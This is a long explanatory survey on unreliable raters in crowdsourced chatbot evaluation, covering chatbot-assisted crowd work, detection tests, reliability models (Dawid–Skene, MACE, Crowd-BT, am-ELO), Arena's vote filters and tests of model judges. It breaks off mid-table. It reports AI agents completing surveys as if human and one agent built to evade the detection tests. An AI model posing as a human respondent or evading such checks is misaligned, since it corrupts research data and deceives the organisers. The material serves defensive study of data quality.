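The highest figure includes people who typed some answers and pasted others. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy and recorded their keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs. They could not be certain who had used a chatbot, and they saw no sign of software completing the survey by itself. All participants had approval rates above 98%, so that common filter did little to keep out chatbot users on Mechanical Turk.

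The study funded by Prolific looked for software completing surveys on its own, which helps explain its low numbers. Its detection tool correctly classified all 125 test surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). Even the 16% flagged on Mechanical Turk may not be chatbots, because their answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while chatbots given the same survey did better than people. The lead researcher, a Prolific employee, suspects old-fashioned scripted bots. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't examine the tool.

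Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, published their materials and tested their checks on 211 people who took the survey in person. Only 2.4% of them failed, so false alarms probably don't explain the 41% failure rate on Mechanical Turk. But people at home may paste text or look up answers more often than people in a supervised room, so not every failure means that AI completed the survey. The checks may also miss workers who only use a chatbot to polish their own answers.

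The three studies therefore agree more than they appear to from their numbers. Mechanical Turk was by far the worst platform in each, and Prolific did relatively well in both studies that report a separate figure for it. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, but researchers still use older datasets that its workers labelled.

Fully automated respondents may be getting more common elsewhere. Robinson reports in *The Bots Have Arrived* that CloudResearch, which runs survey panels, had recently begun to detect AI agents working on its platforms without a human, after earlier finding none.

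All these figures come from surveys, and none of the participants were comparing two models' answers. A rater who only has to pick A or B can still use a chatbot to avoid a lot of reading, especially with two long answers and a five-minute limit. Unpaid visitors have less reason to delegate a vote, since they can choose not to vote. Someone who automates votes on an open platform more likely wants to promote a particular model.

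### What organisers have tried

The simplest measure is to ask workers not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific, they found no suspected use among 50 people. But fewer than one in ten workers who weren't asked had used a chatbot, so the drop could be due to chance. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites an experiment in which up to 24% of crowd workers still used a language model after being asked not to.

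Organisers can also make copying harder. Xu and Malkin disabled copy and paste for 51 workers on Mechanical Turk. Suspected chatbot use fell, but data quality got worse. Some workers apparently wrote poor answers of their own in place of fluent chatbot ones, since blocking chatbots doesn't make people willing to do the task themselves.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues had more success with detection. Their best single test checked for unnaturally fast or evenly paced typing, very few keystrokes and suspicious pasting. It flagged 37% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and nobody in the in-person group. Another kind of test used invisible text that only software would read, and a third used questions that software can answer but people generally can't. Outside experts who didn't know the tests built six AI agents to avoid detection, and all six were detected.

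The tests never caught a seventh agent, whose designer knew them and could practise on them. It needed 22.5 minutes and $6.23 to complete a survey that took people about 8 minutes and paid $1. Running it would lose money at that price, but the cost of AI can fall quickly. Organisers also have to keep their tests secret or change them often. The best test depends on typing, so it can't check a worker who only clicks on the better answer.

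In 2024, Zhao and colleagues suggested discouraging careless votes by asking workers for written reasons, since giving a reason takes thought. But a worker can now get a convincing reason from the same chatbot that chose the answer, so the text is weak evidence of effort. A record of the worker's keystrokes while entering the reason may be better evidence.

Better pay or longer time limits might reduce the temptation to use chatbots, though higher pay could also attract more fraud. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, a registered trial led from Columbia University, is testing how payments and bonuses affect both and is due to end on 31 December 2026.

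### Why copied judgments are worse than coin flips

A coin flip adds noise that averages out, while chatbots have consistent preferences. Suppose a share q of raters copy a chatbot that prefers model A on a share c of the prompts. If the other raters prefer A at a rate of p, the recorded win rate is

p′ = (1 − q)p + qc

Coin flips are the special case where c is one half. Suppose people prefer model B 55% of the time and the chatbot prefers A 80% of the time. The table shows what happens when 20% of raters take a shortcut.

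| What the 20% do | A's win rate | Result on Arena's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Judge for themselves | 45% | B leads by 35 points |
| Flip a coin | 46% | B leads by 28 points |
| Copy the chatbot | 52% | A leads by 14 points |

In this example, the ranking reverses once about one in seven raters copies the chatbot. More votes would not correct the reversal, because those raters share the same bias.

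Having several raters judge each item also helps less when some of them copy a chatbot. Suppose three raters judge each item, and a third of all raters copy the same chatbot, which always gives the same verdict on a given item. At least two of the three raters will then be copiers on about 26% of items, and the chatbot's verdict becomes the majority verdict on those items.

In surveys by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, responses that failed tests for AI use shifted the results in one direction. When asked how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI, Mechanical Turk participants gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed the responses that failed, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from the in-person average. This shows that such responses can bias a result, but it doesn't show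 that opinions generated by a chatbot caused the bias, because people who use AI on surveys may sincerely think it is acceptable.

A chatbot might sometimes judge better than a tired, rushed worker, but an organiser who wants a chatbot's judgments can buy them directly, choose the model and report which one it was. Labels copied from a chatbot would be especially misleading for a developer who uses them to check a model judge (a language model that grades other models), because high agreement might show only that the two language models tend to favour similar answers.

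Copying from a chatbot can also make ratings look more reliable. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studied 10,461 comparisons of model answers, each judged by two ordinary raters and two experts. GPT-4's ratings were more closely related to a human rater's than the two experts' ratings were to each other. An organiser who scores workers by how well they agree with others could therefore rate someone who copies GPT-4 above an honest expert.

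The researchers tested this by replacing up to 20% of the raters with simulated workers who copied GPT-4, alongside others who guessed or mostly gave the most common answer. The standard checks worked well when there were few copiers and got worse as their share grew. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, both simple agreement and the Dawid–Skene method from the previous section scored the cheaters above the honest raters more than half the time.

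## Finding and discounting unreliable raters

An organiser who suspects that some raters are careless can try to identify them, then drop their ratings or give them less weight. Each method needs different data. Gold questions need known answers, and time limits need a record of how long each rater took. Agreement filters need several people to rate the same items, and statistical models need many ratings from each person. Arena has little of this data, because its visitors write their own prompts and had cast fewer than three votes each, on average, by January 2024.

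### Gold questions and attention checks

A gold question looks like ordinary work, whereas anyone who reads an attention check will pass it. The check might tell the rater to pick the third option.

Even a few gold questions can separate guessing from careful work. Suppose an organiser mixes ten of them, each with two options, into a long task and keeps only raters who get at least eight right. A rater who guesses has about a 5% chance of passing, while one who answers correctly 90% of the time has a 93% chance.

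Passing an attention check no longer proves that a person was reading, since Westwood's survey program passed nearly all the checks it was given. Chatbots can often answer gold questions too, especially those with clear right answers.

Gold questions that resemble the real work are also hard to find when the work requires judgment. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had native speakers of 14 languages judge whether answers about public issues expressed inappropriate values. They had no answer key, so as gold questions they used answers that three language models had all flagged as inappropriate. These made up ten of every fifty items, and the speakers of each language had to flag more than 95% of them.

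All of these items had the same expected verdict, so a rater who flagged everything would have passed the check. However, two people judged each item and a third settled disputes, which would probably have exposed such a rater. The check also measured agreement with language models, including Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers then scored against the finished labels.

### Time limits and behaviour records

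An organiser can also reject work that a rater finished too quickly. For *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked Mechanical Turk workers how long a tweet's author would stay in a city, and set a minimum of five seconds per task. Most people can read about twenty words in that time, but two 350-word answers take nearly three minutes, so a useful minimum has to depend on length. Even then, a careless rater can leave the page open until the minimum has passed, and an honest rater can be rejected for voting within seconds when one answer is a refusal.

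Records of time, typing and pasting have a big advantage over the methods below because they don't depend on which answer the rater chose. Filtering raters by these records therefore doesn't exclude careful people for having unusual opinions. Even so, many organisers filter raters by their answers.

### Agreement with other raters

If several people rated the same items, the organiser can compute how well each rater agrees with the others and drop those who agree least. One method scores each rater by their average Cohen's kappa with every other rater. Another, CrowdTruth, multiplies a rater's agreement with other individuals by that rater's agreement with the combined label, and gives less weight to disagreements on ambiguous items.

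Arena can't use such a filter, because only one person judges each pair of answers. Its video leaderboards were briefly an exception. According to Arena's changelog, members of its Discord server could vote on videos that others had requested. After video voting moved to the main website, which Arena announced in March 2026, only the author of a prompt could vote.

### Dawid–Skene and MACE

Simple agreement counts every rater equally, even when some are much more reliable than others. Suppose one rater who is right 90% of the time says the answer is A, and two who are right 60% of the time say it is B. If A and B are equally likely beforehand and the raters err independently, then

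P(A) = (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.144 / 0.180 = 0.8

Suppose one rater who is right 90% of the time answers A, and two raters who are each right 60% of the time answer B. A majority vote would pick B, but weighting the raters by their accuracy gives A an 80% probability of being right. On this calculation, one rater who is right 90% of the time counts for slightly more than five who are right 60% of the time.

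The organiser doesn't know these accuracies in advance. The Dawid–Skene method estimates them together with the answers:

1. Give each item provisional labels, such as the share of raters who chose each option.
2. Treat those labels as the truth and estimate each rater's error rates. The result is a table, called a confusion matrix, of how often the rater gave each answer for each true label. Also estimate how common each label is.
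3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each label on each item, as in the example above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

An item with an 80% probability of being A counts in step 2 as 0.8 of an A and 0.2 of a B. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the method to votes between model answers, then averages the correct-answer entries in each rater's table to give each rater one reliability score.

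To see how the estimates change, suppose three raters choose A or B on 100 items. They all agree on 30 items and split two to one on the other 70. For simplicity, assume that A and B are equally common and that each rater is as likely to mistake A for B as B for A.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items on which this rater stands alone | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Accuracy, judged against the majority | 90% | 80% | 60% |
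| Accuracy after one round of reweighting | 89% | 76% | 50% |

After one round, rater 1's answer has a 60% probability of being right even on the ten items where both other raters disagree with rater 1. Rater 3 now appears to be guessing at random. The method doesn't require an answer key, but it assumes that the raters' mistakes are independent. If raters 1 and 2 agreed because both liked long answers, the method would count that shared preference as accuracy.

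MACE, published in 2013, describes each rater more simply. With probability θ, called the rater's competence, the rater gives the true answer. Otherwise the rater ignores the item and picks an answer out of habit, choosing answer a with probability ζ(a):

P(rater answers a) = θ × [1 if a is true, otherwise 0] + (1 − θ) × ζ(a)

In MACE, a rater who always clicks "No" has a competence (θ) near zero and a probability (ζ) of 1 of choosing "No" when spamming. If "No" is correct for 80% of the items, this rater will be right 80% of the time, but MACE can still estimate a θ near zero.

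With five possible answers, MACE estimates five numbers per rater and Dawid–Skene estimates twenty, so MACE can work with fewer ratings. But MACE treats every honest mistake as the result of not trying. It also can't describe a rater who misread the scale and reversed every answer, whereas Dawid–Skene's confusion matrix can.

*STABLEVAL* (2026) also estimates a confusion pattern for each rater. It reports that majority voting gave less stable rankings of AI systems when raters varied in quality.

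### Adding reliability to the Bradley–Terry fit

Dawid–Skene and MACE need several ratings of each item. But on a leaderboard, the same models appear in many contests, so its operators can compare a rater's votes with the models' overall scores, even if nobody else saw the same answers.

Crowd-BT, from 2013, gives each rater k a reliability η_k between 0 and 1. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes it as an extension of Bradley–Terry for crowd work. If P(i beats j) is the usual Bradley–Terry probability, then

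P(rater k prefers i) = η_k × P(i beats j) + (1 − η_k) × P(j beats i)

A reliability of 1 gives the ordinary formula, 0.5 means the rater votes at random, and 0 means the rater votes backwards. When there are few votes, the program adds an imaginary competitor that beats every real one once and loses to it once. Otherwise, a model that had won its only two contests would get far too high a score.

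Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed a different formula in *am-ELO*. They multiply the score gap by the rater's ability θ_k, which is not the θ in MACE:

P(rater k prefers i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ_k (R_i − R_j)))

Here R_i and R_j are the models' scores. An ability of zero again means coin flips, and a negative one means voting backwards. The two formulas describe different kinds of weak rater, which shows when one model is far better than the other:

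| An ordinary rater's chance of choosing the better model | Crowd-BT rater with a reliability of 0.8 | am-ELO rater with half the ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 55% |
| 90% | 74% | 75% |
| 99% | 79% | 91% |

The Crowd-BT rater behaves like someone who reads the answers 60% of the time and otherwise flips a coin. The am-ELO rater notices large differences in quality but misses small ones. A careless voter on an open platform probably behaves more like the Crowd-BT rater.

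Without further constraints, am-ELO could also rank the models in reverse order, because flipping the sign of every model's score and every rater's ability leaves all the predictions unchanged. When Liu and colleagues ran this version from five random starting points, two runs gave one order and three gave the reverse. They fixed this by requiring the abilities to add up to 1, which amounts to assuming that most raters vote responsibly.

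To test the method, they took 33,000 Arena votes from 2023 and kept only the 4,321 (13%) from the 42 raters who had cast at least 50. They measured prediction by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Adding rater ability raised AUC from 0.750 to 0.758, a gain about the size of the reported margin of error. The ranking stayed much the same.

The method did better on simulated bad raters, detecting them with an accuracy of 90% to 95%. But these raters were easy to detect. The simulation of "random" voting changed every vote for a model to either a tie or a vote for its opponent. A rater who really flipped a coin would choose the original winner half the time. The result is therefore better evidence that am-ELO can detect raters who vote against the ranking than that it can detect careless ones.

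### Peer prediction

An organiser can also use payments to discourage carelessness. One way is to pay bonuses for correct answers to gold questions, but this requires knowing the answers in advance. Peer prediction instead bases payments on how a rater's answers compare with another rater's, so it doesn't need an answer key.

Giving raters a bonus just for agreeing with each other would fail, because they could all earn it by always choosing the left-hand answer. One simple scheme therefore adds a point when two raters agree on an item and subtracts a point when the first rater's answer to one item matches the second rater's answer to an unrelated item.

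Suppose two raters are each right 80% of the time, and the left-hand answer is better on half the items. They will agree on 68% of shared items, and their answers to unrelated items will match 50% of the time, so the average bonus is the difference, 0.18 points. If one of them flips a coin or always clicks left, both rates are 50% and the average bonus is zero. Subtracting the match rate on unrelated items works like the correction for chance in Cohen's kappa. A rater therefore earns a larger bonus by making an honest effort, provided that the other rater does too.

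However, raters can earn more by using the same shortcut. If both raters always choose the longer answer, they will agree on every shared item and match on half of the unrelated ones, for a bonus of 0.5 points. Copying the same chatbot has a similar effect. In a 2025 study of copied ratings, Zhang, Pang and colleagues used a form of peer prediction that counts only the agreement left after accounting for a chatbot's own answers. An organiser can do this only for shortcuts it has thought of. A careful person whose tastes are the opposite of their peers' would also earn a negative bonus for honest answers. Arena does not pay its raters, so it has no bonuses to adjust.

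### Arena's filters

Chiang and colleagues described a test for anomalous voters in 2024. It compares each of a visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same two models. The record codes a vote for one model as 0 and a vote for the other as 1. For each new vote, p is roughly the share of earlier votes that were at least as high. If only 10% of earlier voters chose the model coded as 1, another vote for it gets a p of about 0.1. After j votes, the test adds up the surprise:

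M_j = −2 × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_j)

Arena flags the visitor if M_j is higher than chance would plausibly produce. It checks at five random points within the first 100 votes, so that cheaters can't prepare for the checks.

The test has little power to detect careless voting. As written, only votes coded as 1 can count against a rater, because any vote coded as 0 gets a p of 1. Where earlier voters split evenly, a vote adds at most 1.4 to the total, but the threshold rises by about 2 per vote, so a rater who votes by coin flip in such contests would never cross it. Even if every contest were split 90 to 10, with the weaker model coded as 1, that rater would have only about a one-in-six chance of being over the threshold after 50 votes, at the stricter of the two settings that Chiang and colleagues tried.

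Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 25 ordinary visitors and 25 anomalous ones, picked by hand for meaningless or repetitive prompts, such as typing "hi" a hundred times. At the stricter setting, it flagged 13 anomalous visitors and one ordinary visitor. The paper reports a "90% true positive" rate, but that matches the share of flagged visitors who were anomalous (13 of 14). The test missed nearly half of the anomalous visitors, though Chiang and colleagues note that these visitors did not always behave abnormally and call the method a first step. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing answers to scientific questions, adopted the same test.

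On 17 September 2025, Arena added a filter that removes all votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns". It described these votes as "arbitrary", meaning that they did not depend on the quality of the answers. Zhao and colleagues call such votes apathetic. On 13 January 2026, Arena began applying its vote filters more consistently across all votes. The rankings barely changed, which might mean that there were few bad votes, that the filters miss many of them, or that the bad votes did not favour any model.

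Arena's changelog doesn't define "anomalous" or specify whether the 2025 filter uses the 2024 test. It also omits how many votes a visitor must cast before the filter can work, how many votes it has removed, and how often it removes honest ones. Publishing exact thresholds would help people evade the filter, but Arena could publish totals without that risk. In July 2025, Arena gave such figures for two other filters. One limits how often the most common prompts count and removes about 10% of votes. The other removes conversations in which the user tries to find out a model's identity, which make up under 4% of votes.

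Outsiders can't easily check the filters. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the Arena votes it analysed don't identify the voter, so nobody could use them to group votes by person and look for odd patterns.

### Known spammers and honest dissenters

To test a filter properly, researchers need data in which they already know which raters were careless. Such data are rare because most organisers delete those raters' answers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) considered 22 datasets for *Balancing Quality and Variation* and found only two they could use. One was DICES, in which 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations and 19 of the raters failed the organisers' quality checks. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers about their experiences, with 40 known spammers.

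The researchers ranked the raters by MACE competence, CrowdTruth quality and average kappa, then removed more and more people from the bottom of each list. On the Mechanical Turk survey, no method classified raters as spammers or honest more accurately than removing nobody, which means that at every cutoff at least half of the people removed were honest. On DICES, kappa and MACE helped only when the researchers removed fewer than 10% of the raters. The best results came from removing 2% to 4%, which is at most five people.

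As more people were removed, every method also eventually moved the average rating on each item further from the average among honest raters. CrowdTruth reduced the variety of opinions fastest. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters with these methods, even though 15% to 19% of the people in their data were spammers.

The filters failed partly because real spammers weren't very random. Most gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. The filters were also much better at finding simulated spammers who answered at random than those who always gave the most common answer. On DICES, MACE found more of the latter than the other methods did, as its design would suggest, but on the survey every method was worse than removing nobody.

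Agreement with other raters is a poor guide to reliability. Suppose 80% of careful raters call each conversation safe, and their disagreements are independent. Two careful raters will agree 68% of the time. Someone who always clicks "safe" without reading will agree with a careful rater 80% of the time, and so appear more reliable than the careful raters. A careful rater with stricter standards, who calls half the conversations unsafe, will agree with the others only 50% of the time, so filtering by agreement would remove that rater first.

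Correcting agreement for chance helps only a little. Anyone who gives the same answer every time has a kappa of exactly zero. A zero would look bad on a task with clear answers, but Zhao and colleagues' four careful students averaged only 0.06, with some negative values.

Some of the people labeled as spammers in these datasets may not have been careless, since honest people sometimes fail quality checks. If so, the filters did somewhat better than the results suggest. But mislabeling is a less likely explanation for the loss of honest opinions as the cutoff rose.

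*NUTMEG* (2025) gives each group of raters its own true labels. This protects a minority view only if the organiser knows which group each rater belongs to and the view is common within that group.

### Filtering until the raters agree

Some researchers keep removing raters until agreement reaches a target, then report that agreement as evidence of quality. Yu and colleagues did this after collecting five ratings per tweet from about 2,500 workers, all with approval rates above 95%. For each batch, they calculated MACE competence, discarded all ratings from the lowest-scoring worker, and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha, repeating the process until alpha reached 0.6. The final alpha averaged 0.68, which they describe as substantial agreement. After all their quality checks, an average of 2.5 ratings per tweet remained.

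A procedure like this can produce high agreement even if every rater is careful. Imagine ten people who compare a long and a short answer to each of many prompts. Six always prefer the short one and four always prefer the long one. If the filter removes members of the minority one at a time, agreement changes as follows:

| People removed | Remaining raters who prefer short / long | Pairs of raters who agree | Alpha |
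|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 / 4 | 47% | −0.07 |
| 1 | 6 / 3 | 50% | 0.00 |
| 2 | 6 / 2 | 57% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 6 / 1 | 71% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 6 / 0 | 100% | 1.00 |

With a target alpha of 0.6, the organiser would stop only after removing everyone who liked long answers. The published alpha would be perfect, but it would leave out 40% of the original opinions.

Yu and colleagues' raters may have made the same mistake. The researchers also had language models label the tweets, and the models matched the workers on only 36% of them, compared with about 46% expected by chance given how often each group used each label. In the most common conflict, the workers' label was that the tweet's author would leave within a day, and the models' label was that the author would stay for more than a month. The researchers classified 353 such conflicts and concluded that in 266 of them the workers had judged the stay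 at a particular place, such as a church, instead of the whole city. Workers who misread the question in the same way would agree with one another, so MACE would rate them as competent.

The models could also have been wrong, and the researchers decided whose labels to keep. But the workers' labels scored only 0.37 against the final ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so an alpha of 0.68 was little guarantee of accuracy. Reporting agreement before and after filtering, along with the share of ratings removed, would let readers see how much of the agreement came from the filter. Removing raters for failing gold questions or time checks before measuring agreement would avoid most of the problem.

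### Comparing whole rankings

Zhao and colleagues suggested comparing raters' overall rankings of models instead of their individual votes, since careful raters who disagree about many answers may still rank the models alike. A platform could compute a ranking from each rater's votes and look for raters whose rankings are far from everyone else's.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) provides some support. It uses MultiPref, in which two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair of answers. When both crowd workers agreed and both experts agreed, the two groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet both groups ranked the six models in the same order. Jha warns that this was partly luck. The same differences between the groups would have a 28% chance of moving at least one model on a six-model leaderboard and an 86% chance on a ten-model one. Each group's ranking also drew on about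 20,000 judgments, far more than any one visitor makes.

Individual rankings look much less promising. For *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) examined 13,383 Arena users and found only 115 who had voted at least 25 times. They correlated each of these users' model rankings with the overall ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo scores and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores. A filter based on the Bradley–Terry rankings would therefore have flagged most of these frequent voters as suspicious.

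Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that people's preferences differ widely. Some of this variation must be real, but the large gap between two methods applied to the same votes suggests that much of it is noise. These users had entered 59 different prompts on average, and the data cover 20 models, so each model appeared about six times per user. A win rate from six comparisons has a standard error of about 20 percentage points.

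A platform could use the votes more efficiently by checking how often each visitor chooses the higher-ranked model, which is close to what am-ELO does. Suppose a careful voter does this 65% of the time and a random voter 50% of the time. Telling them apart, with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other, takes about 115 votes from each visitor. It takes over 1,000 if the careful voter's rate is only 55%, which is the first-placed model's predicted win rate against the fifteenth on Arena's November 2026 leaderboard.

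This check would still count against careful people who consistently prefer unpopular models. A fairer version would split each person's votes in half and check whether both halves favour the same models. Those careful people would pass, while people who vote at random or always click left would usually fail. However, people who always pick the longer answer would also pass, and very few visitors cast enough votes to produce a meaningful ranking from each half.

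## How many human judgments are needed, and what automated signals can add

Every filter leaves an organiser with fewer votes, so it helps to know how many a comparison needs. If n people vote independently and a share p of them choose model A, the 95% confidence interval for A's win rate is about

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Near an even split, p(1 − p) is 0.25, so an interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points requires 385 votes, and one of plus or minus 2 points requires about 2,400. Halving the width always requires four times as many votes.

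A study needs more votes than this to detect a gap reliably. If A's true win rate is 55%, a study with 385 votes has only about an even chance of producing an interval that excludes 50%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 780 votes. An 80% chance of confirming the 7-point lead at the top of Arena's November 2026 leaderboard would take nearly 20,000 direct votes between the two models.

### Several votes from the same person

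The formula assumes that every vote is independent, but twenty votes from one person carry less information than one vote from each of twenty people. A rater who likes long answers will favour the wordier model again and again, and one person's prompts also tend to resemble each other. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of votes per rater and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same rater. With 20 votes per rater and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The organiser then needs about 750 votes instead of 385 for a margin of error of plus or minus 5 points, and about 4,700 instead of 2,400 for plus or minus 2. An organiser who collected 385 votes and ignored this correlation would report a margin of plus or minus 5 points when the real margin was 7.

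Asking the same raters for more votes soon stops helping. The table keeps ρ at 0.05.

| Raters | Votes per rater | Total votes | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 205 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 336 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 393 |

However long they work, these twenty raters can never provide more information than 400 independent votes.

Repeated judgments from the same person are mainly a problem for small panels, since the average visitor to Arena votes only a few times. But some visitors vote far more often. A platform that can identify its voters can account for this by resampling people instead of individual votes when it calculates confidence intervals.

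### More items or more raters per item

An organiser who can afford 500 judgments will estimate an overall win rate much better by having one rater judge each of 500 items than by having five raters judge each of 100. The design effect applies here too, with m as the number of raters per item. The correlation ρ is roughly the raters' kappa, since both measure how much more alike two judgments of the same item are than two judgments of different items. With a kappa of 0.4, the design effect for five raters per item is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6, so their 500 judgments are worth only about 190 independent ones.

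New items also cost money, because someone has to find or write the prompts and run the models. If an item costs as much as c judgments, the most efficient number of raters per item is about

√(c × (1 − κ)/κ)

If an item costs as much as four judgments, this gives two or three raters per item when kappa is 0.4, and six when kappa is 0.1. A reasonable compromise is to use one rater for most items and several for a random sample, which is enough to measure agreement.

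The closest evidence comes from *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), which used simulations to study a test of whether a language model can replace a human rater. When the model was better than the raters, the test detected this 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Using more than three ratings per item helped only a little. These figures describe the power of that particular test, so they are only a rough guide to how many judgments are needed to compare two chatbots.

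Another way to reduce the number of judgments needed is to give both systems the same inputs. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) measured the benefit on six machine translation datasets. Using different source texts for the two systems increased the variance of the estimated difference by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. In the worst case, an organiser would need nearly three times as many judgments for the same precision. Arena already avoids this extra variance within each vote, because both models answer the same prompt.

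### When two votes decide first place

Even tens of thousands of votes may not settle which model is best. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of votes whose removal changes a ranking. There are too many sets to try them all, so they estimated each vote's influence on the score gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores. The refit confirms any ranking change they report, but the method can miss others.

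| Data | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, judged by experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

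On Chatbot Arena, the two votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing them moved it from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Upsets like these affect scores most because each vote pulls on a score in proportion to how far the result departs from the prediction. If a model has a predicted 90% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down nine times as hard as a win pulls it up. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, labeled both votes atypical, but they weren't necessarily careless, since a weak model sometimes writes the better answer.

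The result is less alarming than it sounds, because two such upsets lower the score of a model with 5,000 votes by only about a third of a point on Arena's scale, while ordinary sampling error is five or six points. The two GPT-4 versions were practically tied, so listing one above the other on a leaderboard did not reflect a measured difference. Removing a random 1% of the votes, or about 575, left the same model first in 77% of trials.

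Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more stable because it used experts and carefully designed questions. But MT-Bench also compared only six models, and fewer models usually means fewer near ties. The basketball result shows that a ranking can be fragile even when no raters are involved.

Confidence intervals do not remove the problem. The researchers also tested ranks like Arena's, in which models with overlapping intervals can share a place, and removing 29 votes (0.05%) was enough to change which models shared first place on Chatbot Arena. Some sensitivity is inevitable with any cutoff, since two intervals can barely overlap. But the intervals estimate only how far the scores would move if the platform drew another random sample of independent votes from the same source. They don't show whether a few unusual votes decided the order, and they can be too narrow when some people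 vote many times. A platform could also publish how many votes would have to be removed to change each of the top places.

Collecting more votes can also change what a score measures. When Arena began counting comparisons made inside ordinary one-model chats in May 2026, it said that the extra votes would tighten its intervals and stabilise ranks faster, and that they involve longer queries, harder prompts and more coding. The new scores therefore describe performance on a different mix of requests.

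### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

A model judge can produce far more judgments than people can. The difficulty is showing that they are good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a procedure in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that compares the judge with individual people instead of requiring it to match a combined label perfectly:

1. Have at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and have the model label them too.
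2. Set one person aside. For each item, calculate how well that person's label matches the other people's labels, and how well the model's label matches them.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the model's lower cost. The researchers used an ε of 0.2 when the raters were experts and 0.1 when they were crowd workers.
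5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests.
6. Accept the model if it passes against at least half of the people.

Suppose that on 100 items, the person does better on 22, the model does better on 18, and they tie on 60. The model then does at least as well as the person on 78% of items, and the person does at least as well as the model on 82%. With an ε of 0.2, the model has to beat 62%, which it does comfortably. With an ε of 0.1, it has to beat 72%, and its 6-point lead is too small to be significant with 100 items. Whether the judge passes therefore depends on how much accuracy the organiser will trade for a lower cost, and passing doesn't mean the judge is better than a person.

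Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed under at least one version of the prompt. None passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare two chatbots' conversations, which is the task most similar to Arena's. The models were from 2024, and the MT-Bench data had only 120 items.

The test also requires the same people to label every item, which is often impossible with crowd workers. Omar and colleagues removed that requirement. Their method repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's label. The model passes if the replacement doesn't lower Krippendorff's alpha by more than 10% of the distance between the human alpha and 1.

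They tested 18 newer models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and 47% with the best prompt for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 datasets. No model passed on the other four, which included one about persuasion and another about loneliness. On one image dataset with known correct answers, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of those passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

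The method stops working when human raters hardly agree. Suppose their alpha is 0.05. Replacing one of three raters with a random judge removes the agreement from two of the three pairs, so alpha falls to about 0.02. The loss of 0.03 is within the margin of almost 0.1, so the random judge passes. With an alpha of 0.3, the loss would be 0.2 and the margin only 0.07, so the random judge would fail. In the simulations, random judges began to pass when human agreement was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, but most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that.

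### Sending uncertain cases onward

A judge doesn't need to be equally good on every item. Subasic and colleagues, whose raters often disagreed about UPHELD's dialogues, compared model judges with the raters' most common answer:

| How far the human raters agreed | Yes/no judge matched them | Five-point judge matched them |
|---|---|---|
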